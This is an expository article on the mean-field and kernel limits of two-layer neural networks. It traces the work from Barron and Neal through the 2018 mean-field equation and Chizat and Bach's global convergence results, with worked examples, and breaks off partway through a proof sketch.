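# Mean-field and infinite-width limits of two-layer neural networks, and how far they describe finite deep networks

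## Two-layer networks and the idea of infinite width before 2018

An infinite-width limit describes a neural network in the idealised case where a layer has infinitely many neurons. Researchers study such limits because training a finite network involves many interacting parameters, and much of that detail averages out when there are many neurons. In 2018 several groups derived the mean-field limit, an equation for how the distribution of neurons in a network with one hidden layer changes during training. The kernel limit, from the same year, describes a different regime, in which each neuron's parameters hardly change. Both limits build on ideas from the preceding 25 years.

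Treating a network as infinitely wide is an idealisation like the ideal gas. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles, yet it accurately describes a finite parcel of real gas. Physicists can therefore predict the pressure without tracking individual molecules. A limit is useful in this way only if it keeps the behaviour people care about and systems of realistic size are already close to it, and both conditions are open to doubt for neural networks.

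### The network and how it learns

A neuron takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to the total. The result, σ(w·x + b), where w is the list of weights, is the neuron's activation. One common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Sigmoids are bounded activation functions that approach 0 for very negative inputs and 1 for very positive ones.

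A hidden layer is a row of neurons that all receive the same input. With a single hidden layer, the output of the network is a weighted sum of the activations:

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), with i running from 1 to N.

The number of neurons N is the width, and the number of hidden layers L is the depth. Here L = 1, but researchers call this a two-layer network because they count the layers of weights (the w's and the a's). Each neuron has D = d + 2 parameters, θᵢ = (aᵢ, wᵢ, bᵢ).

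Training means adjusting the parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. This theory usually uses the squared error, (y − f(x))², where y is the right answer for x. The training loss is the average of this error over n training examples. The goal is to make the population risk small, which is the expected error over the distribution that the data come from.

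Gradient descent finds the direction in which the loss falls most steeply, takes a small step that way, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the direction from one or a few examples at a time. As the step size approaches zero, the path approaches a smooth curve called the gradient flow, which is usually easier to analyse.

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, write out the SGD step for the network above. When the example (x, y) arrives, neuron i moves by

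2s · (y − f(x)) · ∇ᵢ[aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)],

where s is the step size and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to that neuron's own parameters. (Strictly, the gradient carries another factor 1/N. They absorb it into s, since otherwise the neurons of a very wide network would barely budge.) The last factor concerns neuron i alone. The other neurons affect it only through the single number f(x), which is an average over all of them, and that is why a description of the population as a whole looks possible. Mei and colleagues also let SGD use each example only once, so that it descends the population risk and not the loss on a fixed training set.

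### Neurons without labels

Suppose a network has a one-dimensional input and three ReLU neurons with parameters (a, w, b) equal to (2, 1, 0), (−1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 0). At x = 2 the activations are 2, 1 and 0, so the output is (4 − 1 + 0)/3 = 1. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the output for any input, but it does change the network's position in the nine-dimensional parameter space. The six possible orderings therefore give six different points that represent the same function, and in general a network with N distinct neurons has N! such points.

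We can remove this redundancy by treating each neuron as a point in D-dimensional space and recording only where the points are. Each of the N neurons contributes mass 1/N at its point (in the example, mass 1/3 at each of three points in three-dimensional space). The resulting probability distribution, called the empirical measure, determines the output for every input and therefore the risk.

The empirical measure also makes networks of different widths comparable. Duplicating every neuron in the example gives a network with six neurons but the same empirical measure, and because of the factor 1/N it computes the same function. One can then ask whether the empirical measures of wider and wider networks converge to a fixed distribution, perhaps a smooth one in which no individual neurons remain.

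The relabelling symmetry also explains much of the difficulty of training. A global minimum is a setting of the parameters with the lowest possible loss. A local minimum has the lowest loss only among nearby settings, and gradient descent can get stuck there. A loss is convex if its value halfway between any two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points, and every local minimum of a convex loss is global. If the three-neuron network fits its data perfectly, so does the copy with the first two neurons swapped. Halfway between the two copies, both of those neurons are (0.5, 1, −0.5), and the output at x = 2 is 0.5 instead of 1. A convex loss that is zero for both copies would also be zero halfway between them, so this loss is not convex.

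The risk is convex as a function of the empirical measure. Mixing two measures equally gives exactly the average of their networks' outputs, and the squared error of an average never exceeds the average of the squared errors.

### Dividing by N or by √N

The factor in front of the sum determines which infinite-width limit the network approaches. Suppose N = 10,000 and the terms aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) start out as independent random numbers of order one, with mean zero. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the sum has a typical size of √N, or 100. Dividing by √N gives an initial output with a typical size of 1, while dividing by N gives one of 0.01, which goes to zero as the network widens.

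Suppose that N = 10,000 and training has to raise the output by 1. With the factor 1/N, the sum must grow by 10,000, so each term must rise by 1 on average, which is as large as the term itself. With the factor 1/√N, the sum must grow by only 100, which takes a coordinated shift of 0.01 per term. At N = 1,000,000 that shift falls to 0.001, while under 1/N it is still 1. Neurons must therefore move an appreciable distance under the 1/N scaling, which is called the mean-field scaling. Under 1/√N, the output can change while each neuron stays close to its starting point. This leads to the kernel limit, where a fixed neural tangent kernel governs training.

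The choice of scaling determines whether an infinitely wide network can learn features, meaning that the hidden activations for a given input change during training. According to Simon and colleagues, researchers disagree about the full definition of feature learning but accept this as the minimum. By that standard, the network can learn features under the mean-field scaling but not under the 1/√N scaling with ordinary random initial weights.

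### From Barron to the particle view, 1993 to 2017

By the early 1990s mathematicians had proved that sigmoid networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, given enough neurons. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, worked out how many neurons are enough. On a ball of radius r, some network with N neurons approximates the target function f with a mean squared error of at most (2rC_f)²/N. The number C_f measures how strongly f oscillates. It is the integral, over all the waves that make up f, of each wave's strength times its frequency.

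The input dimension d does not appear in the exponent. Older methods add up fixed functions, such as polynomials, and adjust only the coefficients. For the same class of targets, Barron showed that no choice of N fixed functions can do better than order (1/N)^(2/d). If d = 20 and we ignore constants, an error of 0.01 requires about 100 neurons, compared with 10²⁰ fixed functions. The whole advantage comes from adjusting the w's and b's to fit the features to the target.

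Barron's proof already contains an infinitely wide network. It represents the target as an average of neurons over a suitable probability distribution, then draws N neurons at random from that distribution. The squared error of their average falls as 1/N. The proof shows only that good neurons exist, and no known algorithm provably found them in time polynomial in d. C_f can also grow exponentially with d, though Barron lists many functions for which it grows only like d or √d.

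Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, came to infinite width from another direction in the mid-1990s. *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Neal, 2022), a set of lecture slides, reviews the argument. Practitioners around 1990 often kept networks small to avoid overfitting. Neal thought small networks were implausible models, since the function being modelled is seldom a sum of just a few tanh functions. He preferred very wide networks with a probability distribution over the weights. Suppose the weights are drawn independently from Gaussian distributions, and the standard deviation of the output weights shrinks as N^(−1/2), which is equivalent to scaling the sum over hidden units by 1/√N. As N grows, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian by the central limit theorem, so the network's random function converges to a Gaussian process.

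Williams, in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, calculated the covariance function that Neal's argument had left unspecified, for certain activation functions and weight distributions. This function gives how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. With it, one can compute an infinite network's predictions from n training examples without simulating a network, in a number of operations proportional to n³.

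The drawback of this limit is that each output weight goes to zero, so the hidden units are, in Neal's words, "individually of no importance". Neal also looked at output weights with much heavier tails, such as a Cauchy distribution whose scale is proportional to 1/N. A few neurons then keep large output weights however wide the network is, and can act as features found from the data, but there is no feasible way to compute directly with that limit. In both cases the theory covers randomly drawn weights and Bayesian inference, not gradient descent.

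*Convex Neural Networks* (Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues, 2006) used infinite width to make optimisation convex. If a network contains every possible hidden neuron, only the output weights are left to learn, and the loss is convex in those weights. With a penalty on the sum of their absolute values and the hinge loss, a standard loss for classification, some optimal solution uses at most n + 1 neurons, where n is the number of training examples. The paper's algorithm builds such a network one neuron at a time. It inserts the neuron that correlates best with the current errors, refits all the output weights, and stops when no candidate would help, which means it has reached the global optimum.

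Finding that best neuron is the hard part. For neurons with a hard threshold, the search is NP-hard as d grows, so no efficient general method is known, although about n³ steps suffice for two-dimensional inputs. Bengio and colleagues also noted that changing a neuron's input weights from v to v′ is the same as moving its output weight from one variable of the convex problem to another. Ordinary training of the neurons can therefore be seen as moving weight between the variables of a convex problem.

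Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, compared penalising the absolute values of the output weights with penalising their squares. With the squared penalty, taken relative to a fixed distribution of hidden neurons, the problem becomes a kernel method, in effect linear regression on features chosen in advance. This is easy to solve, but the space of functions it can handle is so small that it generally does not contain even a single neuron. The absolute-value penalty lets the network adapt to the target. If the target depends on only s directions in the input, Bach's bound on the excess error falls with the sample size n at a rate determined by s, rather than by the input dimension d as in the bound without assumptions. Like Barron, Bach had no efficient algorithm for achieving the bound, and left open whether one exists.

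Nitanda and Suzuki (2017), in *Stochastic Particle Gradient Descent for Infinite Ensembles*, used gradient descent to train a probability measure over simple classifiers. Their model averages the classifiers over this measure, and each training step moves every point of the measure a small step down the gradient. When the measure consists of N equal point masses, or particles, the procedure is ordinary SGD on the average of N neurons. In an experiment with 20 tanh neurons, it separated two concentric rings of points, which no single neuron could do. For the idealised version with a general measure, Nitanda and Suzuki proved that the mean squared gradient falls below ε within O(1/ε²) steps.

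The gradient can vanish at a measure that is not a global optimum, even though the loss is convex in the measure. Nitanda and Suzuki give a simple example. If all the mass starts at one point, it stays together, so the method reduces to gradient descent on a single neuron and can get stuck in any local minima that neuron has. Convexity guarantees that a better measure then exists, but not that neurons can reach it by moving downhill.

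They could rule out part of the problem. If the measure has a continuous density, the gradient vanishes wherever there is mass, and the region holding the mass (the support) is regular enough, then no other measure with a continuous density on that same region has a lower loss. This is easiest to see when the region is connected, because a zero gradient throughout means that adding a bit of mass has the same effect on the loss anywhere in the region, so rearranging the mass cannot lower the loss. Better positions may still exist outside the region, and having a density at the start of training does not guarantee having one in the long run.

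This did not explain why networks trained by SGD from random starting points kept reaching good solutions of non-convex problems. Bengio and colleagues had already reported the impression that the random start hardly mattered with many hidden neurons. Mei and colleagues noted that SGD might reach a global optimum, either because there are no bad local minima or because it somehow avoids them. If it reaches only local optima, their good performance on new data needs explaining. Proofs existed for particular activation functions and data distributions, but they relied on delicate calculations that were hard to extend to other cases. The question was largely open for two-layer networks in general, even with unlimited data. For deep networks, *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning* (Zeger and Pilanci, 2026) still lists non-convexity among the things that limit theoretical understanding.

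## The mean-field equation of 2018

To make it easier to study whether SGD finds a global optimum, Mei and colleagues tracked the distribution of the neurons during training instead of the N individual neurons. They showed that in a wide network this distribution obeys a partial differential equation, the type physicists use to describe the flow of heat or gas. The equation does not contain N, so the distribution changes in nearly the same way in a network with 10,000 neurons as in one with 1,000,000. Three other groups published closely related results in May 2018.

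### A potential and an interaction

Write σ*(x; θ) = a σ(w·x + b) for what a neuron with parameters θ contributes to the sum, and E for the average over the data distribution. Multiplying out the square in the population risk E[(y − f(x))²] gives the constant E[y²], a term in y·f(x), which is a sum over neurons, and a term in f(x)², which is a sum over pairs of neurons:

R_N = E[y²] + (2/N) Σᵢ V(θᵢ) + (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ U(θᵢ, θⱼ),

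where V(θ) = −E[y σ*(x; θ)] and U(θ, θ′) = E[σ*(x; θ) σ*(x; θ′)].

The neurons resemble particles in a gas. V is an external potential, which is low where a neuron's contribution correlates with the target outputs. U is an interaction energy, which is high when two neurons respond similarly to the same inputs, so they repel each other. The data affect training only through V and U, which stay fixed throughout.

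A sum over neurons divided by N is an average over the empirical measure. Replacing these averages by integrals gives a risk for any probability distribution ρ over the parameters:

R(ρ) = E[y²] + 2 ∫ V(θ) ρ(dθ) + ∬ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ) ρ(dθ′).

If ρ is the empirical measure of N neurons, R(ρ) equals R_N, and if ρ is a smooth density, R(ρ) is the risk of an infinitely wide network. Mei and colleagues showed that the risk of the best network with N neurons exceeds that of the best distribution by at most K/N. As in Barron's proof, they draw the N neurons at random from the best distribution. K bounds the mean squared contribution of a single neuron drawn this way.

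In this notation, the convexity noted earlier comes from U. Suppose we mix two distributions, taking a share 1 − s of ρ₀ and a share s of ρ₁. The terms with E[y²] and V change linearly in s, so any curvature comes from the last term. With ν = ρ₁ − ρ₀, the coefficient of s² is

∬ U(θ, θ′) ν(dθ) ν(dθ′) = E[(∫ σ*(x; θ) ν(dθ))²].

This is the average of a square, so it cannot be negative. (Mathematicians call a function U with this property positive semidefinite.)

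### The velocity of a neuron

To see how training moves neuron i, differentiate R_N with respect to θᵢ. The result is (2/N) ∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρ), where ρ is the current empirical measure and

Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ′).

Substituting the definitions of V and U gives Ψ(θ; ρ) = −E[(y − f(x)) σ*(x; θ)]. So Ψ is low where a neuron's output would correlate well with the network's remaining errors, y − f(x). Each neuron moves downhill on Ψ, which changes shape as the other neurons move and the errors change.

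Mei and colleagues absorb the factor 1/N into the step size, because otherwise a neuron in a network of 1,000,000 would move a hundred times more slowly than one in a network of 10,000. After this rescaling, each neuron has the velocity

v(θ) = −2 ∇Ψ(θ; ρ)

at any width. For exact gradient flow the rescaling only changes the unit of time.

SGD follows this velocity only on average. With rescaled step size ε, each step moves the neuron by ε·v(θ) plus random noise. Mei and colleagues define the time after k steps as t = kε. When ε is small, even a short time interval contains many steps, so their noise mostly averages out.

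### From moving neurons to a moving density

One can describe a moving crowd by following each person or by recording its density at each place. The survey *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (Peyré, 2025) uses this switch between tracking particles and tracking their density to connect neural network training with generative models and transformers.

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, make the switch in a few lines. Take any smooth function χ of the parameters and average it over the neurons. As neuron i moves with velocity v(θᵢ), the value χ(θᵢ) changes at the rate ∇χ(θᵢ)·v(θᵢ), so

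d/dt ∫ χ(θ) ρₜ(dθ) = ∫ ∇χ(θ)·v(θ) ρₜ(dθ).

If ρₜ has a density, integrating the right-hand side by parts moves the derivative from χ to the product ρₜv. Because χ was arbitrary, the density itself must satisfy

∂ρₜ/∂t = −∇·(ρₜ v) = 2 ∇·(ρₜ ∇Ψ(θ; ρₜ)).

This is the mean-field equation. It is a continuity equation, which means that it has the form ∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρv) and conserves mass. In one dimension, the mass between two points p and q changes only because mass flows in at p, at rate ρ(p)v(p), and out at q, at rate ρ(q)v(q). The equation is nonlinear because the velocity v depends on ρ through Ψ.

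The derivation did not assume that N is large. Under exact gradient flow, the empirical measure of even three neurons satisfies the integrated form of the equation, with χ. Width matters only for the starting point, because N random draws from an initial distribution ρ₀ resemble ρ₀ more closely as N grows. A proof of the limit must show that similar starting points lead to similar trajectories and that the noise of SGD vanishes.

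Mei and colleagues proved both for any fixed training time, as N goes to infinity and ε goes to zero. They assumed that the activation function is bounded and that V and U are smooth. Their explicit error bound is small when N is much larger than D and ε is much smaller than 1/D. The proof uses propagation of chaos. In a wide network, the average through which neurons affect one another is almost deterministic, so neurons that start independent stay nearly independent.

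### An example by hand

Suppose each neuron has one parameter θ and contributes θx, the right answer is y = x, and E[x²] = 1. The output is then mx, where m is the mean of θ over the neurons. The definitions give V(θ) = −θ and U(θ, θ′) = θθ′, so

R(ρ) = 1 − 2m + m² = (1 − m)².

Next, Ψ(θ; ρ) = −θ + θm = −(1 − m)θ. Its slope is −(1 − m) everywhere, so every neuron moves at the same speed, 2(1 − m). The mean moves at that speed too, which gives dm/dt = 2(1 − m) and therefore

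m(t) = 1 − (1 − m(0)) e^(−2t).

If the neurons start with a standard Gaussian distribution, their mean m(0) is 0 and the risk is 1. At t = 1 the mean has reached 0.865 and the risk has dropped to 0.018. The distribution keeps its shape as its mean moves towards 1.

Any distribution with mean 1 has zero risk, including one with all its mass at θ = 1. Training produces the shifted Gaussian because it moves every neuron by the same amount. The distribution after training therefore still depends on the initial distribution, even though the network computes the same function in every case.

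### Steepest descent over distributions

Gradient descent needs a notion of distance, since "steepest" means the greatest drop per unit of distance travelled. For the mean-field equation, the appropriate distance between two distributions is the Wasserstein distance W₂. It is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

For two sets of N equally weighted points, computing W₂ means finding the pairing with the smallest average squared distance. Suppose we move points at 0 and 1 to 2 and 3. Sending 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 gives an average squared distance of 4, while sending 0 to 3 and 1 to 2 gives (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The first pairing is better, so W₂ = √4 = 2.

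The mean-field equation is a Wasserstein gradient flow, the path of steepest descent of R when W₂ measures distance. More concretely, for a short time τ the next distribution is approximately the one that minimises

R(ρ) + W₂(ρ, ρₜ)² / (2τ).

The first term rewards a lower risk and the second penalises moving mass far. Peyré calls this the analogue of the implicit Euler method, a standard way of solving ordinary differential equations in small steps.

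We can check the formula on the example of neurons θx. Shifting every neuron by m′ − m changes the mean from m to m′ with the smallest possible squared distance, (m′ − m)². We therefore minimise (1 − m′)² + (m′ − m)²/(2τ), and setting the derivative to zero gives m′ − m = 2τ(1 − m′). Dividing by τ and letting τ go to zero gives dm/dt = 2(1 − m), as before.

It also follows that the risk never rises along the flow. It falls at the rate 4 ∫ |∇Ψ(θ; ρₜ)|² ρₜ(dθ), which is the average squared speed of the neurons, so it stops falling only when every neuron has stopped moving.

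### Why convexity does not settle the matter

Although the risk is convex in ρ, training may not reach a global optimum, because it moves mass continuously. Convexity concerns mixtures, in which mass disappears in one place and reappears in another, and training cannot move mass this way. For example, if the neurons occupy two regions of parameter space separated by a gap that none of them crosses, the share in each region stays fixed, even if changing it would lower the risk.

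The risk is convex along mixtures but not along transport paths, as a slightly richer example shows. Each neuron now contributes a·w·x, with two parameters a and w, and the target is still y = x. The risk is still (1 − m)², but m is now the mean of the product aw. A network with all its neurons at (a, w) = (1, 1) fits perfectly, and so does one with all of them at (−1, −1). An equal mixture of the two also fits perfectly, as convexity requires. But if we transport the neurons in straight lines from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), they are all at (0, 0) halfway, where the output is zero and the risk is 1.

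The point (0, 0) is also a trap of the kind that Nitanda and Suzuki described, where all the mass starts at one point. A neuron at (a, w) has velocity 2(1 − m)(w, a), which is zero at the origin, so a network that starts with every neuron there never moves. In this state Ψ = −aw, which is zero at the origin and negative wherever a and w have the same sign. Moving a little mass to those places would lower the risk, but all the mass is at the origin and stays there.

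In general, ρ is a stationary point of the flow if ∇Ψ = 0 wherever ρ has mass. For ρ to be a global minimum, Ψ must also equal its minimum over the whole parameter space at those points.

If a functional is convex along transport paths, its gradient flow brings it towards its minimum at a known rate. Peyré's book *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives the standard result that, after time t, the functional exceeds its minimum by at most W₂²/(2t), where W₂ is the distance from the starting distribution to a minimiser. The risk of a two-layer network is generally not convex in this sense, so its convergence needs separate arguments.

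The starting distribution can determine whether the risk reaches zero. In the last example, suppose that a and w start out independent, with mean zero and some spread. Then m starts at 0 and dm/dt = 2(1 − m) E[a² + w²], which is positive as long as m is below 1. The neurons spread out along the diagonal a = w, m rises to 1, and the risk goes to zero. Training gets stuck at the origin only if the neurons start with no spread. One of Mei and colleagues' experiments shows a trap that catches a wider range of starting distributions.

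### Two Gaussians with the same centre

Mei and colleagues tested the equation on artificial data for which they could calculate V and U. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is a Gaussian vector whose standard deviation in every direction is 1 + Δ when y = +1 and 1 − Δ when y = −1. Both classes are centred at zero, so no straight boundary separates them.

The two classes differ in the length of x. For d = 40 and Δ = 0.8, typical lengths are about 11.4 and 1.3. The task would be trivial if the network received the length as an input, but it has to compute the length from neurons that each respond to x along a single direction. The neurons in this experiment have no offset and no output weight. Their activation is −2.5 for inputs below 0.5 and 7.5 for inputs above 1.5, and rises linearly in between.

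The mean-field description helps here because of symmetry. The data distribution is unchanged by rotation. If the initial distribution of weight vectors is too, it stays that way throughout training, so the 40-dimensional equation reduces to a one-dimensional equation for the distribution of their lengths r = |w|. No finite set of neurons has this symmetry, so the equations for the network itself can't be simplified in the same way.

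The reduced problem is simple when d is large. For an input from the first class, the products w·x over weight vectors of length r are approximately Gaussian with standard deviation (1 + Δ)r. Let q₊(r) be the average activation of these neurons, and q₋(r) the corresponding average for the second class, with 1 − Δ in place of 1 + Δ. As d goes to infinity, the risk becomes

½ (1 − average of q₊)² + ½ (1 + average of q₋)²,

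where the averages are over the lengths of the weight vectors. Training has to find lengths that bring the first average close to 1 and the second close to −1.

Mei and colleagues trained 800 neurons on this task with d = 40, Δ = 0.8 and ε = 10⁻⁶, starting from Gaussian weights with lengths of about 0.8. They recorded histograms of the lengths after 10³, 4 × 10⁶ and 10⁷ steps, which correspond to times of 0.001, 4 and 10. They also solved the one-dimensional equation for infinite d, using 400 particles that each represented a length and pooling 100 random starts. The histograms closely matched this solution, even though d and N were finite in the network.

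At Δ = 0.2, the weight vectors' lengths stayed so close together that a single particle was enough to predict how the risk fell. This agrees with a calculation showing that, for d = 40 and Δ between 0.03 and 0.42, the risk is lowest when all weight vectors have the same length and their directions are spread evenly. Above 0.42, the best distribution contains a range of lengths. In further runs across many values of Δ, the risk after 10⁷ steps was close to the theoretical minimum.

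They also proved that SGD succeeds on this task. For any fixed gap between the risk and its optimum, and any fixed probability of failure, SGD with a step size proportional to 1/d gets within that gap after a number of steps proportional to d, provided that d is large enough and N is at least a constant times d. Each step uses a new example, so the number of examples needed is also proportional to d and does not depend on the number of neurons, N.

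The equation does not contain N, so the time T it takes to get close to the optimum does not depend on N. SGD covers this time in T/ε steps. The theorem requires the initial lengths to have a bounded density and the initial risk to be below 1, which is the risk of always predicting zero. It does not specify how T grows as the target accuracy becomes stricter.

### Finding the relevant directions

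In a harder version, the classes differ along only s₀ of the d directions. Along these, the standard deviation is 1 + Δ for one class and 1 − Δ for the other, and along the rest it is 1 for both. The network must now learn which directions distinguish the classes. Mei and colleagues extended their theorem to this case when s₀ is a fixed fraction of d, and the number of examples is again proportional to d.

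The experiment used d = 320, s₀ = 60 and 800 ReLU neurons, this time with trainable output weights and offsets. By symmetry, four numbers describe a neuron: its output weight, its offset, the length of its weight vector in the relevant directions, and the length in the remaining ones. For three values of Δ, the risk fell to a very low level, staying nearly flat for long periods and then dropping. The four-dimensional equation reproduced these plateaus and closely followed the average output weight, offset and relevant length for about a million steps.

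The proofs do not fully explain this agreement, because the convergence theorem of Mei and colleagues requires a bounded activation function and ReLU is unbounded. But all these tasks have symmetries that reduce the equation to a few dimensions, and Mei and colleagues warn that the examples are not realistic. Without such symmetries, the equation has as many dimensions as a neuron has parameters, and solving it directly is rarely feasible.

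### A failure predicted in advance

Mei and colleagues also used the equation to design a network on which SGD would fail. They looked for an activation function that makes the state with all weights at zero stable. In that state, each neuron's output is the same for every input, so the network cannot separate the classes.

They made the activation function non-monotone. It equals −2.5 for negative inputs, dips to −4 at 0.5, and then climbs to 7.5 at 1.5. With all weights at zero, the output is −2.5 for every input. Since the labels are ±1, the risk is (3.5² + 1.5²)/2 = 7.25, and raising the output would reduce it. But if the weights grow slightly, the inputs to the activation function reach only the dip, and the output falls further. The gradient therefore pushes the weights back to zero. Much longer weights would reach past the dip and give a good solution.

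The experiment used two isotropic Gaussians with Δ = 0.5, d = 320 and N = 800. When the initial weight vectors had a length of about 0.4, SGD reached a low risk. When they had a length of about 0.1, they shrank almost to zero, the risk stayed high, and the network misclassified half of the inputs. The one-dimensional equation predicted both outcomes.

Training failed in this example even though the network was wide and its initial weights were random and spread out. Width and a convex R(ρ) are therefore not enough for training to succeed. The neurons also lacked trainable output weights, which would have let each neuron change the sign and size of its contribution without changing its direction. This freedom is important in the later convergence proofs.

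### Three parallel derivations

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden started from the same expansion into single-neuron and pair terms and arrived at the same equation. They relied on formal asymptotic arguments, which they expected others could make rigorous. They also derived an equation for the output itself. If f* is the target function, and we measure time so that the factors of 2 drop out, then the output fₜ changes at the rate

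∂fₜ(x)/∂t = −E[Mₜ(x, x′) (fₜ(x′) − f*(x′))],

where E averages over x′, and Mₜ(x, x′) is the average over all neurons of ∇σ*(x; θ)·∇σ*(x′; θ). An error at x′ thus corrects the output at x to the extent that the same parameter changes affect both. Mₜ changes as the neurons move, whereas in the kernel limit it stays fixed.

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden's main addition was to calculate how far a finite network deviates from the limit. The deviations are of order 1/√N at any fixed time, and under certain conditions they shrink to order 1/N late in training. The hand-worked example with neurons θx behaves this way. The mean of N random starting values misses its limit by about 1/√N, and training multiplies this error by e^(−2t), so it falls to about 1/N by the time t = (log N)/4. SGD adds noise from the examples, and they calculated that each step must average over a batch of about N² fresh examples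 to reach the same accuracy. They also trained networks to reproduce the energy function of a model from statistical physics, in up to 25 dimensions, and the errors scaled as they had calculated.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, gave a rigorous proof under different assumptions. Mei and colleagues had assumed that gradients are bounded and do not change too abruptly. Ordinary networks violate this assumption because the gradient with respect to w contains the output weight a, which is unbounded. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos instead required a smooth, bounded activation function and limits on how often the data and the initial weights take extreme values. They showed that SGD keeps the weights from growing too large over any fixed training time.

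They set the step size to α/N, where α is a constant and N is the width, so one unit of training time contains N steps and a wider network sees more examples in that time. Mei and colleagues let the step size ε and the width N vary separately, which let them show that the amount of data need not grow with the width.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos also trained networks with one hidden layer on real data, the 60,000 images of handwritten digits in MNIST, and plotted the distribution of the output weights after training for N = 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000. The last three histograms were nearly identical, which supports the idea that the distribution converges even on data without the symmetries of the Gaussian tasks. However, the networks ended in a softmax function, which the theorem does not cover. The histograms also show only the end of training, and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos did not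 compare them with a solution of the equation.

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, worked in the most general setting, minimising any smooth convex loss over measures, with an optional penalty that need not be smooth. This covers two-layer networks with losses other than the squared error, as well as problems such as recovering a few sharp spikes from a blurred and noisy signal. They proved that if the initial particles converge to a distribution in the distance W₂, the whole gradient flow converges to the unique Wasserstein gradient flow that starts from that distribution. Their analysis used exact gradients, so it does not include the noise of SGD. They used the limit mainly as a step towards a theorem on when the flow reaches a global minimum.

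## Global convergence without noise

Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that if the mean-field flow converges, it converges to a global minimum, provided that the neurons start out spread widely enough. Their proof doesn't require noise in training or symmetry in the data. It relies on the fact that scaling up an ordinary neuron's weights scales up its contribution, so a few well-placed neurons can grow until they significantly affect the network's output. The derivation of the mean-field equation didn't use this property. The theorem doesn't give a training time or a width, and later work shows that training takes extremely long for some targets.

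### Stationary but not optimal

A distribution ρ is stationary if the gradient of the potential Ψ is zero wherever ρ has mass. At a global minimum, Ψ must also take its lowest value at those points. Chizat and Bach sharpen this condition for neurons whose contribution grows with their weights. For these neurons, Ψ is zero at the origin, and if it is negative anywhere, scaling up the parameters from that point makes it more negative without limit. At a global minimum, Ψ must therefore be zero wherever ρ has mass and at least zero everywhere else.

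A small example separates the two conditions. Suppose the data consist of two equally likely examples, x = (1, 0) and x = (0, 1), and the right answer is 1 for both. A neuron with weights w = (w₁, w₂) contributes (w·x)², which is w₁² on the first example and w₂² on the second. If m₁ and m₂ are the averages of w₁² and w₂² over the neurons, the risk is ½(1 − m₁)² + ½(1 − m₂)² and

Ψ(w; ρ) = −½(1 − m₁)w₁² − ½(1 − m₂)w₂².

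If every neuron is at (1, 0), the network gets the first example right and outputs 0 on the second, so the risk is ½. The potential is then Ψ(w) = −½w₂². Its gradient, (0, −w₂), is zero at (1, 0), so no neuron moves. But Ψ is negative everywhere off the horizontal axis, so a neuron placed there would lower the risk.

Now suppose 1% of the neurons start at (0, 1) instead. Since each neuron has velocity −2∇Ψ, its w₂² grows at the rate 4(1 − m₂)w₂², which gives dm₂/dt = 4m₂(1 − m₂). m₂ rises from 0.01 to 0.36 at t = 1 and 0.97 at t = 2, when the risk is about 0.0005. The other 99% stay on the horizontal axis, so only the 1% fit the second example, and the length of each grows from 1 to almost 10.

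This gets around training's inability to move mass across a gap that no neuron crosses. The share of neurons on the vertical axis stays at 1%, but their influence grows almost a hundredfold. As these neurons grow longer, they affect the output in the same way as extra neurons.

### Homogeneity and the starting distribution

A function is positively p-homogeneous if multiplying its arguments by any λ > 0 multiplies its value by λ^p. The neurons in the example are 2-homogeneous. A ReLU neuron a·max(0, w·x + b) is also 2-homogeneous in its parameters, because tripling a, w and b multiplies its contribution by nine. A sigmoid neuron aσ(w·x + b) is homogeneous only in its output weight a, and tripling a triples its contribution.

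Chizat and Bach proved one theorem for each case. Both theorems require a convex loss, such as squared or logistic loss, and allow a suitable penalty on the weights.

The theorem for 2-homogeneous neurons requires the support of the initial distribution to lie in a ball around the origin and to separate a small sphere from a larger one. Separation means that every continuous path between the two spheres hits the support. In two dimensions, a ring of neurons around the origin is enough. If the flow then converges in the Wasserstein distance W₂, its limit is a global minimum.

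For neurons that are homogeneous only in the output weight, the support of the initial distribution must separate the parameters with output weight −r from those with output weight r, for some r > 0. The simplest choice is to give every neuron an output weight of zero and spread the inner parameters, w and b, over their whole space. Again, if the flow converges, it converges to a global minimum.

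In both cases, if increasingly wide networks start from samples that approach the initial distribution, their risk tends to the minimum as N and t go to infinity, in either order. No finite set of neurons satisfies the separation condition, though, because a path can always pass between isolated points.

### Why the flow cannot settle at a bad point

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose 2-homogeneous neurons converge to a distribution that is not optimal. The potential Ψ at this limit is then negative in some directions from the origin. We can choose a negative level −η so that Ψ on the unit sphere is below −η in some directions and has a non-zero slope at the edge of this set. These directions form a cone. At its edge, the downhill direction points into the cone, so neurons inside cannot leave.

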